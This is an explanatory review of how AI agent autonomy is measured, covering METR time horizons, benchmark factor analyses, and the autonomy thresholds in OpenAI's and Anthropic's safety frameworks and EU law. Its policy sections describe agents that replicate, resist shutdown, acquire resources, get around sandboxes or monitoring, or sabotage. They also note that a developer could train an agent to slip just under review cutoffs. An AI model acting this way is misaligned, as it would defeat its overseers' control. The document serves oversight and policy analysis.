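Agents appear much more capable on METR's tasks than in these records of real work. Naam's calculation, described earlier, compared time horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from METR's results gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon in Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person no more than about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. Naam took Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and limits.

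The size of the gap changes by a factor of about four depending on which models Naam compared. The much lower ratios given earlier, 33 and 41, come from extrapolating for the same models that the companies' data cover.

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. METR's formula has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so success rates in two time bands are enough to fit it. Taking the logarithmic midpoints of the bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these estimates for unassisted work.

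| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October horizon at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, but it is much less certain than the horizon at 50%, because it requires extrapolating to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly at 80% success may therefore be weak evidence about growth at 50%, where the horizon more than doubled in seven months by the same calculation.

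METR's latest results put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If this means 40 hours at 50% success, it is 18 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's October data.

Some of that gap could come from how people estimate task time. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an estimate for OpenAI's work might be based on a researcher who knows the company's software. If newcomers would need three times as long, the internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be nearly seven hours on METR's measure, and the gap would be sixfold instead of 18-fold.

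The delegated tasks are also a selected sample. Researchers may do simple jobs themselves when that is quicker, and keep the hardest ones because they don't trust an agent with them. They may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them, and any agent that sometimes failed at possible tasks would have no 80% horizon. METR's suite should contain few impossible tasks, because people have completed many of the tasks in it and METR removes or repairs those it finds to be faulty.

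Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks and to two others. One is that the capability index may be a poor basis for extrapolating METR's results. The other is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which is hard to check because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam's own explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also acknowledge a measurement problem, describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

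Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its own records, arguing that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the smooth growth in the longest turns, the improvement in its employees' results as they intervened less, and the contrast with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

The contrast with METR's horizon is weak evidence of unused ability. As Anthropic acknowledges, it compares how long a task would take a person with how long the agent actually runs. An agent that works about seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes, about the length of the longest turns, so it could use all of its measured ability without working for five hours. The results from Anthropic's employees are better evidence that people could often intervene less, but the models also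 improved during those months.

Naam and Anthropic could both be right about different tasks. People may supervise agents too closely on routine programming, while agents may be worse than METR's results suggest at research that requires judgement. Epoch AI's test supports Naam on such research, since the models fell short even though nobody interrupted them. A company could test this further by randomly selecting some of the tasks its employees have already chosen to delegate and letting agents do them without intervention. Comparing the success rate with that of the other delegated tasks would show how much the agents had needed help.

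### What the records reveal about each component

Usage records are most informative about task length, but only if someone estimates how long a person would take to do the same task. An agent that spent 40 minutes waiting for a program to finish would get a high score if the score were based on turn length alone. OpenAI avoids this problem by using estimated human time, although an error in the estimates would shift the whole horizon, as it does for METR.

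The evidence on error recovery is less direct because people often help the agent recover. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a dissatisfied user. It counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and there was firm evidence, such as a passing test. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, it found that 4% of novices' troubled sessions and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

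Recovery in everyday use therefore seems to depend on the person as well as the agent. The difference between more and less expert users may be exaggerated, since Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person could look less expert because the session went badly. A better measure of the agent's own recovery would be how often it fixes a failed test before the user writes again, though this would miss errors that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

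Claude Code's interactive sessions provide almost no evidence about goal initiation, because a person's instruction starts every turn. Claude makes about 30% of the planning decisions, but this mostly shows that it forms sub-goals under someone else's goal. The API data include agents that run regular checks with no person present. An operator may have written those checks into the agent's instructions months earlier, so a high autonomy score does not show that the agent chose the job.

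The records show when agents ask for access to resources but reveal little about whether they could get it by themselves. An agent that uses a paid account may have opened it itself or received it from its operator. Anthropic also leaves out groups of actions that involve too few tool calls or customers, so a single agent that earned money and rented its own server would probably not appear in the results.

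## Whether the components rise and fall together

Researchers have mostly tested task length, error recovery, goal initiation and resource acquisition in separate studies with different agents, so the results don't show whether an agent that does well on one component also does well on the others. The best argument for a single scale depends on this, because one number loses little information if all the components rise together.

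How much information a single autonomy score loses depends on how strongly its components correlate. If two component scores follow bell-shaped distributions and correlate at 0.9, they rank a randomly chosen pair of agents in the same order about 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 67% of pairs, and at 0 they agree on half.

### What it means for one factor to explain most of the variance

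Suppose 100 models take five tests, and a researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, for a total of 5. Principal component analysis finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of this total as possible. If the tests are uncorrelated, it captures a fifth of the total, the same as a single test. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, it captures (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the total, which is 84% when *r* is 0.8.

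"The first component explains 84% of the variance" means that one number per model reproduces most of the differences between models across the five tests. It doesn't mean that a single ability causes the scores, or that the remaining 16% is random error.

Factor analysis is a related method that divides each score into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test. Its percentages usually refer only to the shared part, so they are not directly comparable with those from principal components. Both methods need a rule for how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the corresponding factors from random datasets of the same size.

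### Studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models' abilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Across 29 models and 27 tasks, it found three factors, which it interpreted as language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) then used a few principal components of benchmark scores to predict models' performance on other tasks, including agentic ones.

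Larger studies have usually found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the figure at almost 70%. In human test scores, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. However, parallel analysis would have allowed up to three factors in the second study, and another 2026 study used a more permissive rule and kept eight. The number of factors thus depends on the researcher's rule for keeping them as well as on the models.

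The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, relies on benchmark scores rising and falling together. It gives each benchmark a curve that relates a model's index to its expected score, so two models can get comparable index values even if they were tested on different benchmarks. In support of the index, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Benchmarks in the same category correlated only slightly more strongly (0.79) than those in different categories (0.68).

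### Agentic skill as a possible second dimension

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for anything the index missed. The first principal component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, such as those for operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

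This second component was only borderline significant. Some of its weights had to be negative, because the method makes it uncorrelated with the first component, whose weights are all positive. It therefore shows that Claude models were better at agentic work than their general level would predict, not that they were bad at mathematics in absolute terms.

A breakdown of the index by subject shows a similar contrast among newer models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the general index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is, then recalculates the models' scores from the benchmarks in one field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these results:

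| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering. The highest index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress, and Fable 5.1's three-point lead on software engineering equals between two and three months.

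Such differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives a range of about three points either way for GPT-5.5 Pro's overall index. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October, a change as large as the original gap between the two models. The pattern across generations is better evidence than this one comparison. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than expected from their overall index. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

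### Factor studies of agent benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) directly tested whether agentic and professional work form a separate factor. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks. Four involved paid professional tasks or several steps of tool use, such as typing commands or serving a bank's customers. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all 12, and a model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations.

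The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Agentic skill did not count as a separate dimension under the rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four agentic benchmarks clustered on one of them. Their average loading on that factor, a measure of how strongly a test reflects it, was 0.72, compared with 0.32 for the other eight benchmarks. This agrees with Epoch AI's second component, but both results are exploratory, and Zhu's three factors were strongly correlated with each other.

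Zhu also hid each agentic benchmark in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the squared error by about a sixth. Three factors beat the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but did worse than it with methods based on decision trees. Most of the predictive power therefore came from a single number, at least for ranking this set of models. The 11 predictors included the other agentic benchmarks, however, so the result doesn't show that ordinary tests alone can predict agentic skill.

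*PACE* (2026) argues for that stronger claim on the grounds that a benchmark of software repairs requires planning, writing code and checking it, abilities that cheaper tests without tools already measure.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of agent results, which covers 745 agents and 30 benchmarks. A single capability score calculated from these results ranked models much as the ECI does (rank correlation 0.84). But progress differed by kind of work. Agents had nearly reached the maximum score on tests of choosing and calling functions and improved fastest at programming, while office work remained the hardest for them. Benchmark totals can also hide differences between tasks. A study cited in *Messier* found about five times as many dimensions in results for individual tasks as in the totals.

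### A shared trend can look like a shared ability

Nearly all these samples mix older and newer models, which can produce a strong general factor even when the abilities are unrelated. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies across a school because both increase with age, but the correlation would be much weaker among children born in the same month.

Suppose that two scores for an agent, one for error recovery and one for resource acquisition, are

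recovery = *T* + *a*

acquisition = *T* + *b*

Here *T* is a trend that depends only on the release date, and *a* and *b* are independent variations between agents. Across several generations, *T* has a variance of 9, while *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 10. The scores share only *T*, so their covariance is 9 and their correlation is 0.9. The first principal component explains 95% of the variance.

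Agents released on the same date all have the same *T*. Only *a* and *b* vary among them, so the correlation is 0 and the first component explains 50% of the variance, the minimum for two tests. Both scores rank the same agent higher in 86% of pairs drawn from all generations, but in only half of pairs from the same date. Someone choosing between this month's agents would learn nothing about resource acquisition from their recovery scores, even though the correlation was 0.9 in a study of several generations.

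Epoch AI warns that this effect helps to explain some of the high correlations involving METR's time horizons in its own data. A trend could also have either of two causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, developers separately improve many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Claude's particular strengths are some evidence for the contingent case, since they match what Anthropic has concentrated on.

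### How much remains after adjusting for date

Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting a time trend to each benchmark and analysing how far each model lies above or below it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's factor analysis, the largest factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

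These drops are much smaller than the fall from 95% to 50% in the invented example. Most of the general factor remained, and parallel analysis still kept only one factor in both studies, which supports a single scale of capability.

Model size may explain part of the general factor that remains after adjusting for date. Companies often release large and small versions of a model together, and the small version tends to do worse at everything. Zhu cites a 2024 study of 591 models in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A buyer comparing only the largest models might therefore see a weaker general factor. Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because if models have a general ability that has grown steadily, subtracting the trend subtracts some of that ability.

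### Few models and similar training

Comparing only models from the same date removes the trend but leaves few models. Even if two abilities are unrelated, a sample of eight models will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in 20. With 30 models, that threshold falls to about 0.36.

Krakauer compared models released close together and found that, on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among those from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. If the drop is real, it could mean that models had begun to specialise as developers trained them to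 reason.

Correlations between benchmarks can mislead when they are based on only a few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

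Adding more models helps less than it would if the models were independent. As Krakauer points out, they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers optimise them for the same well-known benchmarks. If every developer trains its models both to finish long programming jobs and to repair their own mistakes, the two abilities can correlate across all the models on sale even if nothing else connects them. A single company's models can also change a correlation substantially. When Wang and colleagues removed one company's models at a time from their sample of 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

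### Components missing from the data

None of these studies reports a separate result for goal initiation, resource acquisition or permitted autonomy. Krsteski and colleagues define a task as an instruction paired with a starting environment, which rules out goal initiation. Evaluators usually fix permitted autonomy for a benchmark by deciding which tools an agent can use and whether it needs approval. Error recovery affects many of the scores but isn't scored separately.

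A general factor in these benchmarks is therefore evidence that capabilities at assigned tasks rise together. It doesn't show that agents with long time horizons also start their own projects or obtain their own money. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because measures of how models tend to behave seem to follow capability less closely. Reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy, and the models that were best at building towers of blocks did not always make the fullest use of their skills.

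*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same capability. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when their designers claimed to measure the same thing. The designers may have defined safety differently, so this doesn't prove that safety has many separate parts.

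Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on knowledge tests were better at simulated customer service (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Goal initiation likewise depends on a model's tendencies as well as its skills, so it could easily rise more slowly than capability, or fall.

To settle the question, researchers would need to score the same agents on every component. They would have to measure each agent's time horizon, how often it recovers from planted mistakes, what it does without a task, and how often it succeeds at obtaining money or access it lacks. They would also have to record what each agent was allowed to do, so that they did not mistake an agent restricted by its operator for a passive one.

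### A test that could separate the components

A decisive study could start with about 30 models released within a few months of one another, from as many developers as possible and with few small versions of larger models. This would remove most of the shared trend over time and some of the effect of model size, but developers would still train their models in similar ways.

The researchers should measure each component in at least two ways. For example, they could plant mistakes both in software and in customer records. Otherwise, the scores for two components might agree only because both tests involve programming. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Measuring every component by every method would follow a design that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. Repeating each run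 would also let the researchers estimate the random error in the scores and correct the correlations for it.

Each model should also run in several scaffolds. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict an agent's success at coding tasks by adding one number for the model's ability to another for the scaffold's:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*m* + *s* − *d*)))

Here *m* is the model's ability, *s* is the scaffold's contribution and *d* is the difficulty of the task. If *m* and *d* are both 1, a scaffold with *s* = 0 gives a 50% chance of success, and one with *s* = 0.5 gives 62%. Researchers could estimate *s* separately for each component. A scaffold that added 0.5 for recovery and nothing for resource acquisition would have changed one component without the other.

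Trying to change one component at a time would test more directly whether they rise and fall together. Researchers could use the automatic check and the payment method described earlier to separate error recovery from resource acquisition, and two kinds of training to separate goal initiation from success at assigned tasks.

| Change to the agent | Score it should raise | Score that should stay the same |
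|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards useful work nobody assigned | Work started without a task | Success at assigned tasks |
| Training in the subject of the assigned tasks | Success at assigned tasks | Work started without a task |

Task length needs different treatment because better recovery should lengthen the time horizon. The researchers could calculate the expected increase from the fall in unrepaired errors and compare it with the actual increase. If the actual increase were much larger, that would mean the change had improved something besides recovery.

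With 30 models, three scaffolds, four components, two methods, ten tasks and three repetitions, the study would need 21,600 runs. Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 to run five agents on six benchmarks with 1,970 tasks in total, or roughly a dollar a run. At that price, the study would cost a little over $20,000. But if one run in ten were a long task that cost $104, as GPT-6 Sol's simulated year with a vending machine did, those runs alone would cost about $225,000.

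A single scale would be justified if the corrected correlations stayed close to 1 and every intervention moved all the scores together. Low correlations and interventions that moved only some of the scores would favour a profile. If correlations were high across the 30 models but interventions changed one component at a time, one number would rank existing agents well, but a developer could make it misleading by training the next agent differently.

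## How laws and safety policies use autonomy as a threshold

Regulators and AI companies can use thresholds to tie decisions, such as whether to release a model, to measurements. When a system crosses a threshold, new duties apply. Many laws and policies mention autonomy, but few set a threshold for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with broad autonomy thresholds and later replaced them with narrower ones.

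### Autonomy in British and European law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British law that Soder and colleagues took as their model, shifts criminal liability for how a car drives away from the person in charge when the car is in self-driving mode. This threshold is clear and workable because it covers a single activity and depends only on whether the car was in that mode at the time, so a court does not have to decide how autonomous the car is in general.

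The European Union's AI Act (2024) is much vaguer. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A recital, or explanatory note, adds that such systems have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A program meets the autonomy requirement even if a person types in the data, as long as it produces the output by itself. This part of the definition therefore excludes some ordinary software, but it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot and an agent that works all night.

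The Act also mentions autonomy in Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", in which case its developer has extra duties. One criterion is the model's performance on benchmarks and evaluations, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act sets no numerical threshold for autonomy, but it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that it has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered EU businesses can use it.

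Neither the Act nor the guidelines give a unit, test or cutoff for autonomy. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the Act, lists autonomous operation, long-term planning and self-replication as separate capabilities to consider, and leaves companies to define their own levels of risk. This caution is reasonable while measurement is unsettled, but it means a company can't predict how much a model's autonomy will count against it.

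### OpenAI's single category and its division

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It divided model autonomy into four levels.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server, **or** do well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase |
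| High | Do open-ended machine learning work on a real codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit with minimal instruction, **or** copy itself out of the company despite current security, **or** do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that rated high or below.

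Because of the word "or", a model's level reflected its most dangerous ability. This suits a judgement of danger better than using the lowest score, which is how the scale for biomedical research agents works. But two models could reach the critical level for unrelated reasons, and the level alone would not show whether to guard against theft of the model or against runaway research. The scheme also treated resource acquisition oddly. It was part of the definition of medium but not of high, and OpenAI elsewhere described autonomy as a prerequisite for acquiring resources.

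OpenAI decided to act when any one of the four categories rose, because capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to the abilities within model autonomy, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided that category into three.

| New category | What it covers | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Accelerating AI research | Stronger security at the high level, and a halt to development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
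| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also rates high or critical in a tracked category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes, to the point of causing severe harm | Promotion to a tracked category |

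OpenAI made only self-improvement a "tracked category", the kind with formal thresholds. It separated self-improvement from the others because it poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow, and requires different tests. OpenAI made the other two "research categories" because it thought its accounts of how they could lead to severe harm were not yet mature.

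*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, agrees that these are distinct threats but objects to giving autonomy and replication a lower status, arguing that autonomy was advancing rapidly and that RepliBench showed models were close to replicating. The texts of the 2023 and 2025 frameworks support the objection. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and replicate by itself would have been rated critical, and OpenAI would have stopped developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI planned to respond by moving replication to a more serious category. Splitting a score doesn't require a weaker response to any part of it, but it makes a weaker response easier to introduce.

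Autonomy also remains part of other thresholds. A model can rate critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level. Here, autonomy means the ability to carry out one dangerous activity alone, which is much easier to test than autonomy in general.

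OpenAI is revising its framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the revision would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence and arguments about risk that developers should have to document before continuing a major training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise these guidelines.

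### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic's policy has gone through more versions, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes since 2023, with reasons for most of them.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation triggers stronger safeguards | Anthropic wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
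| October 2024 | A checkpoint replaces this trigger, and AI research gets its own threshold | Replication at the level first considered did not justify the stronger safeguards, while automated AI research could outpace safety work |
| March 2025 | The AI research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | Anthropic wanted to clarify which capabilities needed safeguards beyond its existing standard |
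| February 2026 | Developers should argue that risk is low, instead of following a fixed list of safeguards for each level | Fixed lists were too rigid, and one company cannot control the risk from the whole industry |
| July 2026 | AI progress must actually speed up to count as dramatic acceleration | Anthropic wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The 2024 checkpoint was based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not automatically require the safeguards. A fixed task length soon becomes outdated. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, which is 14 months at METR's original rate of growth and only about seven at its latest. Such a checkpoint also needs a stated success rate, since by METR's curve GPT-5 would pass at two hours with a required rate of 50% but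 not 80%.

In 2025 Anthropic also stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is one company's judgement, but it is based on the company's experience of trying to fit different risks into a single series of levels.

The narrower thresholds were also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it did not have to rely on those judgements alone.

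Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale normally increases ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year.

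The July revision excludes cases where AI only keeps progress at its usual speed. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, keeping it at the usual speed does not meet the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been.

The speed of progress is not a property of an agent, because the same model could double it at a company with plenty of computing power for experiments but not at one without. This threshold directly measures the outcome Anthropic worries about, but the acceleration may be well under way before anyone can confirm it.

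People already disagree about whether Anthropic has met this threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had, based on a METR investigation in which Cotra was not involved. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra's interpretation is plausible, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so the previous twelve months may not be the right baseline. METR also had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative.

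### Separate grades for capability and permission

OpenAI's 2025 framework accepts two arguments that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, and the other is that restricted permissions prevent it from doing so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts capability and permission on separate scales for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil.

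| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Do one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Make recommendations for people to carry out |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Do multi-step work under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
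| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions under policies set in advance |

An agent's capability level sets its maximum permission level. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, based on the possible damage, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable. The chosen level may be well below the maximum.

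One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in a database that includes live readings from drilling sensors. The review works as follows:

1. The reviewers assess the whole system. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends one subordinate to find the gaps, another to diagnose the cause from the logs and a third to start a repair. Each subordinate is at capability level 3, but together they can plan and complete the whole job, so the system is at level 4. It lacks the continuous self-monitoring and adaptation needed for level 5.
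2. This capability makes permission level 4 the highest available.
3. The reviewers reject level 4 because the agent could start a repair job without supervision. A bad repair could corrupt other data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste computing power.
4. They accept level 3. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene. People can also check the agent's output against independent records.

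If the risk had been unacceptable at level 3, the reviewers would have considered lower levels. An agent that is too risky even at level 1 has to be redesigned. The company can later change the agent's permission without reassessing its capability, for example by allowing it only to make recommendations.

Another of the company's systems analyses about 20,000 field reports a year and advises engineers on oil wells. It is at capability level 3 but only permission level 2, because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment in a well.

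The two scales show why an agent is restricted. The data agent is already capable enough, so a developer who wants to give it more freedom has to make its repairs safer. But the framework has weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues describe the data agent's repairs as reversible but also warn of unnoticed errors, which nobody can reverse until they are found. They also write that a less capable system can have more freedom within a narrow scope, yet the ceiling prevents this. Read strictly, the ceiling would never let a simple program that only recognises faulty parts start by itself, even if a false alarm did no harm.

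Each of the two scales still combines several components. On the capability scale, planning and tool use rise together and adaptation appears only at the top, so an agent that recovers well from errors but plans badly has no obvious place on it. The two deployments show that the company can use the framework, but Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of incidents or errors with and without it.

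### Does a decision need a single score?

The strongest practical argument for a single autonomy score is that a decision has to be yes or no. With several scores, a company and its regulator have more to argue about, and the company can more easily publish the results that look reassuring and omit the rest. This concern is realistic because Staufer and colleagues found that public safety information was missing for many agents. Using a single score, with its formula and cutoff fixed in advance, leaves less room for argument once the results are in.

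However, the dispute over Anthropic's threshold concerns a single quantity, the speed of AI progress. People disagree about its baseline and its cause, and combining it with other measurements into one score would settle neither question. Combining scores also moves some of the argument to the choice of weights, where outsiders may not notice it. A regulator can limit selective reporting by naming the required tests in advance and treating any missing result as a high score.

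A clear threshold does not guarantee a firm response. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a binary trigger that required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic then adopted more flexible responses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

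A regulator can make a yes-or-no decision without combining the component grades into a total. It can set a separate cutoff for each component and act if an agent exceeds any of them, or only if it exceeds a particular combination of them. Unlike averages, cutoffs also work with grades that are only ordinal, meaning they show rank but not the distance between ranks.

### A rule that requires two high scores

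Some company policies already consider autonomy in combination with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's planned response to long-range autonomy applies only if the model also has a high or critical rating for a dangerous capability. OpenAI says that a model with both long-range autonomy and such a rating for cybersecurity could get around its sandbox or monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to control every other risk.

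Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on both the model's capabilities and how people use it. People must rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system must have at least a moderate capacity to operate autonomously and to use subterfuge. Even a highly autonomous model would not cross this threshold if it had no access to sensitive assets.

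Suppose a regulator wants to identify agents that could keep themselves running without their operator. Such an agent would need to complete long tasks and obtain its own money and computing power. The regulator therefore requires a security review for any agent that scores at least 7 out of 10 on both abilities.

| Agent | Task length | Resource acquisition | Total | Review required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
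| E | 7 | 7 | 14 | Yes |
| F | 10 | 4 | 14 | No |
| G | 4 | 10 | 14 | No |

All three agents have the same total, so no cutoff on the total would select only E. E's score on each component is halfway between F's and G's, so its weighted total is also halfway between theirs, whatever the weights. If F and G are both below a cutoff, E must be too. A single weighted score therefore cannot reproduce this rule, although the rule gives a clear yes or no.

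A rule that requires both scores to be high will miss some agents it should cover if the tests are imperfect. If each test correctly identifies a high score 90% of the time and the tests' errors are independent, the rule identifies only 81% of the agents that are high on both components. A developer could also avoid review by training an agent to score 10 on one component and just under 7 on the other. Lower cutoffs would reduce both problems but require more reviews.

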